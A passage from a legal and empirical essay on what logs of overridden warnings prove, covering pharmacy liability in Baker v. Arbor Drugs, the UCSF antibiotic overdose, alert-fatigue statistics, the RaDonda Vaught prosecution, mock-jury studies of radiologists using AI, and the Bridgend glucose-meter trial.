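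These rules leave some doubt about whether the company's knowledge or the pharmacist's counts. In *Happel*, nobody disputed that Wal-Mart knew about both the allergy and the drug. In *Baker*, the store's computer held both prescriptions, but Serafim testified that she did not know about one of them. If a court looks at what the company knew, it could treat the computer's records as enough. If it looks at what the pharmacist personally knew, a technician's override might help the defence, and the pharmacy would then benefit from keeping the warning from her.

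Michigan's later rulings have mostly favoured pharmacies. In *Saukas v. Walker Street Pharmacy, Inc*, Murphy (2005) would have extended *Baker* to dangerous combinations whether or not the pharmacy had advertised, but was in the minority. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the case, although two justices wanted to (*Saukas v. Walker Street Pharmacy, Inc*, 2006).

Tukel (2018), in *Estate of Judith Ann Kelly v. Ohm Specialty Pharmacy, LLC*, called it settled law that pharmacies are generally not liable for filling prescriptions that look valid. Tukel hoped the state's highest court would reconsider, at least for controlled drugs such as opioids, because federal rules already require pharmacists to consider whether those prescriptions are legitimate. Health Law Weekly's *Michigan Appeals Court Dismisses Medical Malpractice Claim Against Pharmacy* (2020) reports that a pharmacy also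 cannot be liable for medical malpractice, but Robin Baker's claim was for negligence.

*Baker* therefore looks like an exception for Michigan pharmacies that advertise a safeguard. This gives them an odd incentive, since a pharmacy with the same software and the same careless technician might owe less if it didn't advertise the software. In a law review article named after the case, *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc*, Eldridge and Smith (1998) soon warned pharmacists about taking on the duty.

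### Public claims that a person reviews AI output

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to answer patients' questions and advertises that a nurse checks every answer before it goes out. The software flags a dangerous answer, but a clerk clears the flag and the nurse never sees it. A patient follows the advice and is injured. This is close to what Robin Baker alleged. Her case would support an argument that the company, having advertised human review, had to carry it out with reasonable care.

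The argument gets weaker the more the facts differ from hers. The general rule that Powell quotes comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, and covers physical harm. It would fit an injured patient much better than someone who lost a loan or a job after a careless review. A patient who had never heard of the nurse would also have trouble proving reliance, though the rule can apply on other grounds, such as carelessness that increases the risk.

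The wording of the advertising claim matters too. Another Arbor commercial said that the computer screened each prescription for interactions and that the pharmacist then filled it carefully. If Arbor had run only that commercial, it could have argued that both things happened. The commercial that promised an informed pharmacist was more damaging. Similarly, a company that advertises "human oversight" promises less than one that advertises oversight by a nurse, because its lawyers could argue that a clerk meets the description.

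Many human-in-the-loop claims appear in contracts or internal policies that the people affected never see. Katzmann thought it debatable whether CVS's internal warnings to pharmacists were comparable to a leaflet for customers. Bolin quotes an earlier Alabama decision in which the pharmacist had advised a doctor and had not dealt with the patient. The court distinguished *Baker* partly for that reason. If an AI vendor promised a hospital that nurses would check its agent's answers, the vendor could cite that decision against an injured patient. The patient could reply that the Restatement also covers harm that results when someone else, here the hospital, relies on the promise.

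Consumer protection and fraud claims depend more on whether the advertised statement was true, and a log could be strong evidence of that. If the log showed that no nurse's account had opened a flagged answer in the month before the advertisement ran, the company would have trouble explaining why it made the claim. That would be better evidence of recklessness than Arbor's unfinished software. A single missed flag would prove little about negligence, because due care does not require perfection. The patient's lawyer would want to know how often clerks cleared flags, and would have to ask for records about other patients to find out.

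A company could prevent some of these disputes by allowing only nurses' accounts to clear a flag, a restriction similar in purpose to the special code at Wal-Mart. The log would then show a nurse's name for every override, although a busy nurse might give the clerk the password.

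## The UCSF antibiotic overdose: how warnings stop being read

In 2013, a 16-year-old patient named Pablo Garcia swallowed about 39 antibiotic tablets at a hospital run by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), when he should have had one. Unlike the pharmacist in *Baker*, who testified that she never saw the warning, a doctor and a pharmacist at UCSF each clicked past one.

Robert Wachter, then chief of hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the case for his book *The Digital Doctor*. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he calls the overdose the core of the book and says that UCSF had "the best computer system that money can buy". He could interview the people involved, so his account includes things no log would have recorded.

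### The order's path to the patient

Garcia had a rare genetic disease and had come in for a routine colonoscopy, according to MDedge. One of his regular medicines was Septra, an antibiotic. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), which reports a talk by Wachter, explains that the doctor meant to order one 160-milligram tablet, but an input error turned it into 38.5. The doctor had entered 160 while the software was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so it multiplied the dose by Garcia's weight. The tablets also contained 160 milligrams each, so the number of tablets came out equal to his weight in kilograms. (Accounts of the case variously give 38, 38½ and 39 tablets because of rounding.)

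The software warned the doctor about the dose, and the doctor overrode the warning. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from a US government patient safety site, attributes the overdose in large part to colleagues' advice to the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". To judge the doctor fairly, a court would need to see the warning as it looked that day. If the software used the same box for a slightly high dose and a 38-fold overdose, a doctor glancing at it might not notice the difference.

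The order then went to Benjamin Chan, the paediatric pharmacist. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that the hospital did not let orders pass directly from doctor to nurse, and that Chan had to sign off on every medication order for the children's service. He too went past a warning and approved the dose. The writer Nicholas Carr, discussing the case on his blog Rough Type, sees alert fatigue, distraction and too much trust in automation throughout the chain.

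A $7 million robot, which the hospital had installed in 2010, then put 38½ tablets into bar-coded packages without any warning. Chan told Wachter that the hospital had "eliminated the step of the pharmacist checking on the robot" because the machine was supposed to be so accurate. *The Robot*, another chapter of the book, describes how technicians in the smaller pharmacy upstairs still filled some orders by hand. Carr thinks a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed the error. This is plausible because counting out 38 tablets for one dose takes a while, but the next person in the chain did notice and gave Garcia the tablets anyway.

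That person was a nurse who had worked at the hospital for 10 months. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016), the dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. Instead she scanned the first tablet's barcode, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether Garcia was in some kind of research programme, then gave him the tablets in a cup. Hours later he had a major seizure, but he survived.

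A barcode scan can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it could not catch this error because it compared the tablets with the order, and the order was wrong. The robot had relied on the same order. An audit trail of Garcia's dose might therefore have looked reassuring, with a doctor's signature, a pharmacist's approval, a machine-filled package and a successful bedside scan. The last two steps could not have detected the error. The nurse's doubt was the best human review in the sequence, but it probably left no entry.

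### How often clinicians override warnings

Warnings are easy to ignore when most of them don't matter. PSNet reports that primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system received more than 100 alerts a day in one study. It also says most alerts from ordering software are clinically inconsequential, so clinicians should usually ignore them. But they then ignore the serious ones too. Vendors have been reluctant to remove weak warnings because they fear being held liable if a patient is harmed and no warning appeared. The useless warnings they keep can make a clinician's log look worse, even as they protect the vendor.

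Most studies of overrides cover warnings about drug interactions, not overdoses like Garcia's. In the newest meta-analysis, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and estimated 90%, with an interval of 85% to 95%. Rates in the articles differed far more than chance would explain, so neither average is a good guess for a particular hospital.

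A high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are making mistakes. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that when reviewers judged the overrides, the share they considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. A range that wide mostly reflects which warnings were studied and what standards the reviewers used. Few researchers report the share of inappropriate overrides. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three included it.

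A high override rate can be fairly harmless. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" warnings between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Nearly half of the warnings concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner, and the software caused false alarms by checking for interactions over too long a period. Most of the overrides were probably reasonable, assuming the pharmacists reviewed them carefully.

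Even an appropriate override does not show that anyone read the warning. If 95 of every 100 warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will be right 95 times.

The reasons clinicians choose from a menu don't help much either. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings in 2020. The most common reason, at 33%, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". A lawyer can at least check this reason. If the doctor promised to monitor a patient's potassium and nobody ordered a potassium test that week, the doctor may just have picked the most convenient option.

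Ray and colleagues argue that high override rates don't prove alert fatigue. They would expect fatigued clinicians to override all types of warning at similar rates. In an earlier study they discuss, the rates varied a lot by type, and drug-interaction warnings had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall. Doctors may have misjudged those warnings, or the warnings may have been badly designed. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. To do this, a hospital would have to regularly judge whether responses were appropriate, as well as count them. They have not yet tested this measure.

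Averages can also hide large differences within one hospital. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that 96.91% of mandatory alerts led to the interception of a faulty prescription, compared with 54.2% of warnings and 0.99% of reminders. The combined rate is about 33%. Doctors who can't easily get past a mandatory alert have to change the prescription whether or not they read the explanation, so the high rate for those alerts isn't evidence of careful reading.

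### Does it help to show fewer warnings?

Showing fewer warnings is the obvious remedy, and it has some experimental support. Baysari and colleagues (2020) gave 127 university students 60 prescribing tasks each, with few, a medium number or many warnings. Students who saw few warnings spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each one, compared with 10.8 seconds in the medium group and 10.2 in the group with many. Almost all of the drop was between the low and medium groups, so a hospital with many warnings might have to remove most of them before anyone read the rest more carefully.

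The number of warnings per patient may matter more than the total. In a 2017 study of primary care that PSNet summarizes, clinicians were more likely to override warnings when one patient had set off several, but overall workload and repeated exposure to the same warning made no difference. The lack of effect from repeated exposure is a little surprising, since people often blame alert fatigue on seeing the same warning many times.

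Results from real hospitals are less encouraging. The 2024 meta-analysis found that override rates stayed high even where hospitals had significantly reduced the number of warnings. O'Sullivan and colleagues found 18 studies of ways to reduce alert fatigue, but only five of the 44 studies they reviewed measured what happened to patients. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Baysari says there is limited evidence that alerts change practice or improve patients' outcomes, particularly in hospitals.

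A hospital could also easily lower its override rate by switching off the warnings its doctors override most often, including some that matter. The rate would fall even if doctors read the remaining warnings no more carefully than before.

### How long a warning stays on screen

Display time, the interval between a warning's appearance and its dismissal, seems like better evidence of reading. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson, Wachter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest set of measurements here, covering 1,226,644 pop-up alerts that 3,796 doctors and other providers saw at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. The median display time was 2.4 seconds for inpatient alerts and 3.6 seconds for outpatient alerts. Providers closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds.

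A doctor can read some alerts in 2.4 seconds but not others. At the 240 words a minute used for the discharge example, a person reads about ten words in that time. One of Duke's alerts had only seven words: "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses." Another, which told the doctor that a patient seemed to need irradiated blood products, had 30 words and would take more than seven seconds to read, though a doctor who had seen it before could recognize it much faster. Elias and colleagues accept that providers may have read and understood some of the alerts they closed quickly, but they think many of those closed in under two seconds were dismissed out of habit.

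They also measured how long a new Duke alert about uncontrolled blood pressure stayed on screen. The median was 10 seconds in the first two months, fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. Doctors may have been reading less, or they may have learned what the alert said and where to click.

Patient safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the rest. Doctors may have given them more attention, but the safety alerts were also rarer, probably harder to understand and more likely to require typing or a change to the order. Inpatient alerts that required a typed answer or a choice from a menu had a median of 7.1 seconds, and some of that was time spent answering. A hospital could therefore lengthen its display times by adding a compulsory text box, which a busy doctor could get past by typing a full stop.

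These times should not be combined directly with the override rates above, because Elias and colleagues left out drug-interaction warnings, which Duke's system could not time accurately. Researchers have studied that type of warning most, and a lawyer seeking its display times elsewhere may find a similar gap.

A clinician's next action can be more informative than how long an alert stayed on screen. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care doctors had opened from a list. After 208 of them (33.8%), the doctor went straight to the patient's record. Doctors did so after 17 of the 31 alerts that recommended a change of medicine. Opening the record is good evidence that the doctor noticed what the alert said. Not opening it is only weak evidence that the doctor didn't read the alert, because the remaining alerts stayed on screen for a median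 of 15 seconds, long enough to read a short message and decide that it needs no action.

### How many overrides follow a reading?

Suppose that clinicians read 30 out of 100 warnings and override 80% of those, or 24. They also override the 70 they don't read. Clinicians had then read the warning in 24 of the 94 overrides, or about 26%.

In general, if r is the share of warnings that clinicians read and a is the share of those that they override, the share of overrides that followed a reading is

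ra / (ra + 1 − r)

The result depends much more on r than on a.

| Warnings read | Overridden after reading | All warnings overridden | Overrides that followed a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 94% | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | 85% | 18% |
| 60% | 80% | 88% | 55% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 88% |

The overall override rate in the last row, 82%, is close to the 79.8% that O'Sullivan and colleagues estimated, but this doesn't show that most clinicians read warnings before overriding them. The same overall rate is possible with much less reading. If clinicians override 80 of 100 warnings and never accept one unread, they must have read at least the 20 they accepted. They could have read only those 20, so that no override followed a reading, or all 100, so that every override did. The share of overrides that followed a reading could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and narrowing that range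 requires measuring reading separately.

The assumption that clinicians override every unread warning matters less. If they accepted a tenth of the unread warnings, perhaps because "cancel order" was the default button, the share in the first example would rise only from 26% to 28%.

The time a warning stays on screen can help show whether the clinician read it before overriding it. Suppose, in the first example, that clinicians take under three seconds to close 90% of the warnings they don't read, but only 10% of those they read and then override. Of the 94 overrides, about 65 would be quick, and clinicians would have read the warning in only 4% of those. The other 29 or so would be slow, and clinicians would have read the warning in 76% of those.

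Those percentages are invented, and they could easily be too optimistic. If the warnings are short and familiar, people who read them might still close 60% within three seconds. Then people would have read the warning before 19% of the quick overrides and 58% of the slow ones. A hospital could estimate the real percentages by tracking the eye movements of a sample of clinicians, but not from the log alone. The same calculation applies to approval prompts for AI agents.

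### One doctor's override

Suppose a hospital had done all this work and found that doctors had read the warning before 26% of overrides. A patient's lawyer might then tell a jury there was a 74% chance that the doctor in this case hadn't read the warning. That would be a mistake unless both the doctor and the warning were typical, and there are good reasons to doubt that. At Duke, 5% of providers saw about 41% of the alerts, so an average over alerts gives heavy weight to a small group who are interrupted often. A doctor outside that group may read nearly every alert, and even a doctor who skips the reminder about sunglasses may stop to read a warning about a large overdose.

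The hospital's lawyer could also misuse averages, by arguing that a doctor who overrode a warning did what most doctors do. Most doctors override most warnings because most are irrelevant, which is a poor excuse for overriding a warning that the dose was 38 times too high.

As with the attending's other discharges, the doctor's own history would be more useful. If the log showed that the doctor had closed the last 200 dose warnings in about a second each, regardless of content, and closed this one just as quickly, a jury could reasonably infer that the doctor hadn't read it. If the doctor usually spent ten seconds on such warnings and often changed the dose afterwards, a one-second override would look more like a lapse or an accidental click. Neither pattern would be conclusive, since the doctor might have checked the dose with a colleague moments earlier.

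Averages are better evidence about the hospital. If its doctors dismissed thousands of long warnings after one second each, that would be strong evidence against a public claim that they consider every warning.

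## The Vaught prosecution: how an override looks after a death

In March 2022 a Nashville jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a former nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, over the death of a patient, Charlene Murphey. A doctor had ordered Versed, a sedative, but Vaught injected vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing. She had used the override function to take it from a dispensing cabinet, a computerized cupboard that records who removes which drug. Fatal medical errors usually lead to a malpractice suit or a licensing hearing, but Vaught faced a criminal trial, in which prosecutors argued that the override was reckless.

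### What the cabinet recorded

Murphey, 75, came to the hospital on December 24, 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she went for a PET scan and asked for something to calm her because she was claustrophobic. An anonymous tip later brought in federal inspectors, whose findings are in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018).

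| Time on December 26 | Event | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2:47 p.m. | A doctor's order for Versed enters the system | Cabinet report |
| 2:49 p.m. | The pharmacy verifies the order | Cabinet report |
| 2:59 p.m. | Vaught takes out vecuronium by override, with no order for it | Cabinet report |
| Unknown | Vaught injects the drug | No entry in the chart |
| 3:29 p.m. | Staff call the emergency team | Hospital's timeline |

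The order lists a time of 3:00 p.m., perhaps because the dose was due then. Anyone who saw only that time might think Vaught had gone to the cabinet before the doctor ordered anything. She told the inspectors that she hadn't charted the injection because her manager said the new record system would capture it.

According to a case summary from the University of Florida (2022), the cabinet listed the Versed order under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught looked for Versed in Murphey's profile and didn't find it. She then switched to override, which opened a much larger set of drugs, typed "VE" and chose the first result. She was talking to a trainee at the time.

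The hospital's head of risk management testified that Vaught said the order wasn't in the system yet, but the cabinet report shows that the pharmacy had verified it ten minutes before the override. Still, a nurse used to late orders could easily have assumed this one was late too when it was listed under an unfamiliar name.

The cabinet's log could show which drug Vaught took, but not which drug she believed she was taking. The best evidence of her belief was a plastic bag on which she had written "Versed", although the vial inside was labelled vecuronium.

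### The warnings

Prosecutors said in court filings that Vaught had overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups about a paralysing drug, according to KFF Health News' *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry*. They also pointed to the vial's cap, which read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent", and noted that vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid, while Versed is a liquid.

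Accounts of the on-screen warning differ. A hospital employee told the inspectors about a red box with a message that overrides should be for STAT (urgent) orders. But NewsChannel 5's *Second day of testimony concludes in trial for RaDonda Vaught* (2022) reports that Terry Bosen, who ran the hospital's medication safety programme, described a pop-up about a paralysing agent, as well as a label on the drug's pocket in the cabinet.

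The wording matters because a nurse might have seen the message about urgent orders many times a day, but a message about paralysis should have stood out. The trade blog HIStalk reports that prosecutors said one pop-up would also have required a reason for the override. If so, whatever Vaught entered would be much better evidence of her thinking than the override alone.

The cap is stronger evidence of carelessness than the override. Vaught had to push a needle through the top of the vial, and she admitted that she had turned the vial to read the mixing instructions without checking the name. The cabinet's records showed that she had taken out Versed six times before, so the powder should have surprised her. She did find it odd, but concluded that the hospital had bought a substitute during a drug shortage. Prosecutors mocked this explanation. Hospitals do switch products during shortages,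 so it isn't absurd, but reading the label would have settled the question.

### A choice to ignore danger?

The jury rejected the main charge, reckless homicide, and convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison. In May 2022, Judge Jennifer Smith gave her three years' probation with judicial diversion, so the court would erase the conviction if she completed the probation. Prosecutors had opposed the diversion but not the probation, according to Court TV (2022).

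The difference between the two homicide charges affects what an override can prove. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person fails to notice a serious risk they should have noticed, and the failure is a gross departure from ordinary care. Jurors don't give reasons, but the verdict fits the view that Vaught never realized she was putting Murphey in danger. The neglect conviction may have had little to do with the override, because she also left Murphey unmonitored after the injection.

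The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that collects reports of drug errors, thinks even this verdict was unjust. Its *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) argues that prosecutors confused breaking a rule with disregarding a risk. Vaught knew she was using an override, but she probably saw no danger in it because nurses at the hospital used overrides every day. This is a good argument against the recklessness charge but a weaker one against negligence, because a nurse can be negligent without seeing any danger, and because the case against Vaught also included her failure to read the label.

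ISMP also accuses the prosecution of outcome bias, or judging a decision by how it turned out. It says nobody would have brought charges if Murphey had survived. That is probably right, though prosecutors can't charge anyone with homicide unless someone dies. The bias is more worrying when jurors use the death to decide how dangerous the override looked beforehand. If the first drug on the list had been Versed, the log would have contained almost the same entry, and probably nobody would have looked at it again.

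Kentucky's legislature responded to the case by unanimously passing a law in 2024 that gives health workers immunity for mistakes on the job, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary* (2026).

### How common overrides were, and who could count them

Vaught told the state nursing board that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. ISMP gives a similar figure, almost two dozen, and says various nurses made them. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse and prosecution witness, testified that all nurses were having delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get past them. HIStalk reports that other nurses cited emails from the hospital telling them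 to override.

Bosen testified that the hospital had fixed the cabinets' technical faults weeks before Murphey died, according to Advisory Board (2022). This weakens the defence a little, but nurses may well have kept using a shortcut after they stopped needing it.

The base rate matters because an override is evidence of carelessness only if careless nurses use overrides more than careful ones do. Nurses used 20 overrides in three days of Murphey's care. At that rate, nurses on a unit with 20 patients would use almost 50,000 a year. Her care may not have been typical, but if overrides are anywhere near that common, using one is almost no evidence that a nurse was careless.

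Prosecutors could reasonably reply that many of those overrides were for things like bags of fluid. A more useful figure would be how often nurses used an override to take out a paralysing drug that nobody had ordered. Even that might be fairly common in intensive care, where doctors sometimes need such a drug quickly to put in a breathing tube. It would be much rarer for a patient who was awake and waiting for a scan, but measuring how rare would require combining the cabinet's log with patients' charts.

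Vanderbilt was in the best position to produce these figures, but it has never confirmed or denied that its nurses widely used overrides in 2017 to get around delays. It had little reason to volunteer the figures, because a high number would have helped Vaught and made the hospital look worse. The hospital had already fired her, told the medical examiner that Murphey died of natural causes, and reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing the death. A state investigator testified that health officials thought the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the state did not penalize it.

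Vaught's lawyers could have tried to subpoena the records. They called one witness, while the prosecution called 16. ISMP criticizes them for not explaining the hospital's failures to the jury. It also repeats an allegation that the jury was not allowed to hear about similar errors at the hospital.

The hospital's later changes are some evidence that its setup of the cabinet was part of the danger. In March 2018, it took vecuronium off the list of drugs available by override. It kept a similar drug, rocuronium, on the list because it judged that doctors might need it in an emergency. After the inspection, it also changed the search so that nurses had to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug.

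There is no good national count of such errors either. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found seven other cases since Vaught's arrest in 2019 in which hospital staff typed three or fewer letters and gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. One involved the same two drugs. Hospitals don't have to report most mix-ups, so the true number is probably much higher.

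Prosecuting a nurse over an override can also change what later logs show. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports that Theresa Collins, a travel nurse who followed the trial, said she would no longer override for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait. If many nurses did the same, hospitals would record fewer overrides and their cabinets would look safer, but the harm from delayed drugs would be much harder to find in a log.

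### Why vendors warn about everything

The cabinet's warnings didn't stop Vaught, but prosecutors could use them against her. Ridgely and Greenberg described a similar problem with the drug-interaction warnings that doctors see in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012). They had made a shorter version of the argument in RAND's *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* (2011).

Vendors fear being sued over a missing warning, but if the software does warn and the doctor dismisses the warning, the patient can use the log to help sue the doctor. Drug makers can generally meet their duty to patients by warning the prescriber, and Ridgely and Greenberg think it reasonable to assume that software makers would get similar protection. That gives vendors another reason to warn about almost everything. Many vendors' contracts also bar hospitals from changing how severe a warning appears.

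Doctors then get more warnings than they can read, while the software records evidence that they ignored them. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22". It might discourage hospitals from buying warning software, even though good software would prevent errors and so reduce lawsuits.

Ridgely and Greenberg found little sign that patients were bringing such suits. A search of one national database of verdicts and settlements returned 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors over drug interactions. A second database returned four results, none of them such a claim. The search terms were narrow, and pharmacy suits like *Baker* show that courts do hear claims about interaction warnings, but vendors may still be overestimating the danger. They may even be increasing it. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a patient could argue that a flood of useless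 warnings is a defect in the product. They thought it unclear which risk was greater.

Their remedy was an agreed list of the interactions that matter most. A vendor that used the list would have a good explanation for why its software hadn't warned about a rare or trivial interaction. They also discussed protecting users of the list from lawsuits, but their initial view was that this would probably be unnecessary if the software worked well and unhelpful if it didn't.

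Critics replied that experts should work on what the warnings say instead of listing drug pairs that doctors should never combine. A warning that explained the danger would help a doctor decide whether the danger applied to a particular patient. It would also make an override better evidence of a considered decision, if the doctor had read the warning. But longer warnings take longer to read, so this approach would also work best with fewer warnings.

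The makers of dispensing cabinets had to decide how much of this responsibility to leave with hospitals. After Vaught's case, ISMP urged them to require five letters in a drug search. Omnicell, one of the two main companies, added the feature in 2020 but left it off by default. The other, BD, planned to turn it on by default but let hospitals turn it off, saying that hospitals were responsible for configuring safety settings. One practical reason for leaving hospitals a choice was that a hospital chain had found its staff struggled to spell drug names, including morphine. But a safeguard that is off by default lets a vendor say it offered protection that the hospital declined.

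### When the warning comes from AI

Radiologists can face a similar problem when an AI system flags something on a scan that they decide is not there. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how jurors might react. They recruited 1,334 American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine, and asked them to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In some versions the radiologist had no AI, and in others the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it.

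Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. The figures were its false discovery rate, the share of flagged scans that contain no abnormality, and its false omission rate, the share of scans passed as normal that do contain one. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that giving error rates made participants less severe towards radiologists whom the AI had contradicted.

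This makes sense because jurors know that the AI was right in the case before them and the radiologist was wrong. If half of the AI's flags are false alarms, a radiologist who disagrees with one may be making a reasonable judgment. Vaught's jury could have used a similar figure, such as how often the cabinet's red box appeared when nothing was wrong. As with override rates, though, jurors who rely on an average can excuse too much if the abnormality was obvious or the radiologist never looked.

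A follow-up study, which Penn State announced in March 2026, used a case in which the AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. When the radiologist had looked twice, 53% did.

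A real jury would hear from experts and discuss the case, so these percentages might be different at a trial. The 22-point gap still suggests that a record of a second look could help the defence. But a log might show only that someone opened the scan twice, and a hospital could turn the second opening into a routine click, as with charts opened just before discharge.

Radiologists could also protect themselves by agreeing with the AI more often. They would then have fewer disagreements to explain in court, but they would catch fewer of the AI's false alarms, and some patients would have unnecessary follow-up tests.

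## The Bridgend glucose-meter trial: when the log itself is wrong

Prosecutors in Wales accused nurses at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend of writing down blood sugar readings for tests they had never done. They relied on the absence of matching tests in the hospital's database, whereas prosecutors in the Vaught trial relied on what a machine had recorded.

Two of the nurses, Claire Cahill and Jade Pugh, worked on a stroke ward in 2012 and 2013. A stroke can make a patient's diabetes harder to control and the patient less likely to notice the symptoms, so regular glucose tests are essential on such a ward. The prosecution said that Cahill had invented readings for six patients and Pugh for four, according to *R v Cahill; R v Pugh*, the trial judge's published ruling of October 2015 (Crowther, 2017). Both pleaded not guilty to wilful neglect.

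Harold Thimbleby, a computer science professor, was an expert witness for the defence. In *Misunderstanding IT* (2018), he says the hospital disciplined about 70 nurses. He thought a shared cause, such as a computer fault, was more likely than 70 nurses independently inventing results. The prosecution believed the nurses had acted deliberately and together. Thimbleby suspects that investigators never had to consider all the nurses at once, because they found them one at a time and each new suspect made the next seem less surprising.

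### How a test could go missing

A nurse was supposed to scan a staff card and then the patient's barcode, test a drop of blood and write the result on paper. The meter stored the result until someone placed the meter in a dock, which sent the data to the hospital's system. Results in the expected form went into a database called PrecisionWeb and from there towards the patient's electronic record. The system put the rest in a "reject" folder, where they stayed until someone dealt with them by hand.

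Nurses could easily cause a rejection without knowing it. If a patient's barcode was hard to scan, some scanned their own card a second time instead. The meter accepted this and gave a correct reading, but the system could not link it to the patient. Thimbleby found about 700 such double scans under 200 nurses' identities, a quarter of the nurse identities in the database. The prosecution planned to use the habit as evidence of bad character, but it was also an innocent reason why a search for a patient's tests might find nothing.

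Results also went missing for reasons unrelated to the nurses. The hospital's server periodically gave its computers new network addresses, and the system rejected uploads from any address it did not yet recognise. The database ran on an underpowered server that needed regular rebooting. Meters also moved around the hospital, and police failed to seize at least two that staff had docked on the ward. In one file, a result reached the database four years after the test. The alleged offences were less than four years old, so Thimbleby thought some of the missing results might still arrive.

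### The folder that nobody had examined

The police had compared the paper notes with roughly 150,000 computer records, and Thimbleby confirmed that the results they reported missing were not in those records. But the experts had only an export from the database. Phillip Starling, the prosecution's expert, had asked for the full original database but had not received it. The prosecution later produced what it called the entire PrecisionWeb system, and Starling found that it matched the export.

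This agreement offered limited reassurance, because both copies came from the same store of accepted results and neither contained the reject folder. The folder had been among the material served early in the case, but no one had recognized its importance, and the prosecution produced it in court only after the jury had been sworn in.

The judge gave Starling and Thimbleby time to examine the folder together, and they wrote a joint report after two days. The folder held 18,546 rejected tests. None matched the missing ones, which seemed to help the prosecution. But the filenames suggested multiple deletions, and the dates were implausible. Accepted tests rose and fell with the number of patients, with dips in August and at Christmas. Rejected tests should have followed roughly the same pattern, but there were long periods with none and short bursts with almost twice as many rejected tests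 as accepted ones. Both experts concluded that significant amounts of data had been lost from the folder.

The prosecution then called Nick Reece, a support specialist from Abbott, which made the meters and the database. He had visited the hospital in 2013 to help with its computer problems, unaware of any investigation, and had moved some rejected results back into the main database. He had kept no notes because he considered it everyday work. He remembered searching for particular staff identities, but not which ones or whether he had found them.

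Thimbleby writes that Abbott's engineer deleted the data, but Crowther did not go that far. The defence itself argued that nobody could tell whether the missing files had gone back into the database or been deleted. A search of the database would have found them if they had gone back, and the prosecution's case might then have had some force. If they had been deleted, the search meant very little.

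Crowther compared PrecisionWeb to a tank and the reject folder to an open pool that might lose water by evaporation and seepage. No one could tell whether a missing result had never been uploaded or had been uploaded and rejected without knowing what both contained. The prosecutor suggested leaving the experts' evidence to the jury. Crowther called this "unrealistic and faintly desperate", given how technical the evidence was and how much the experts agreed, and excluded the database searches as more prejudicial than probative.

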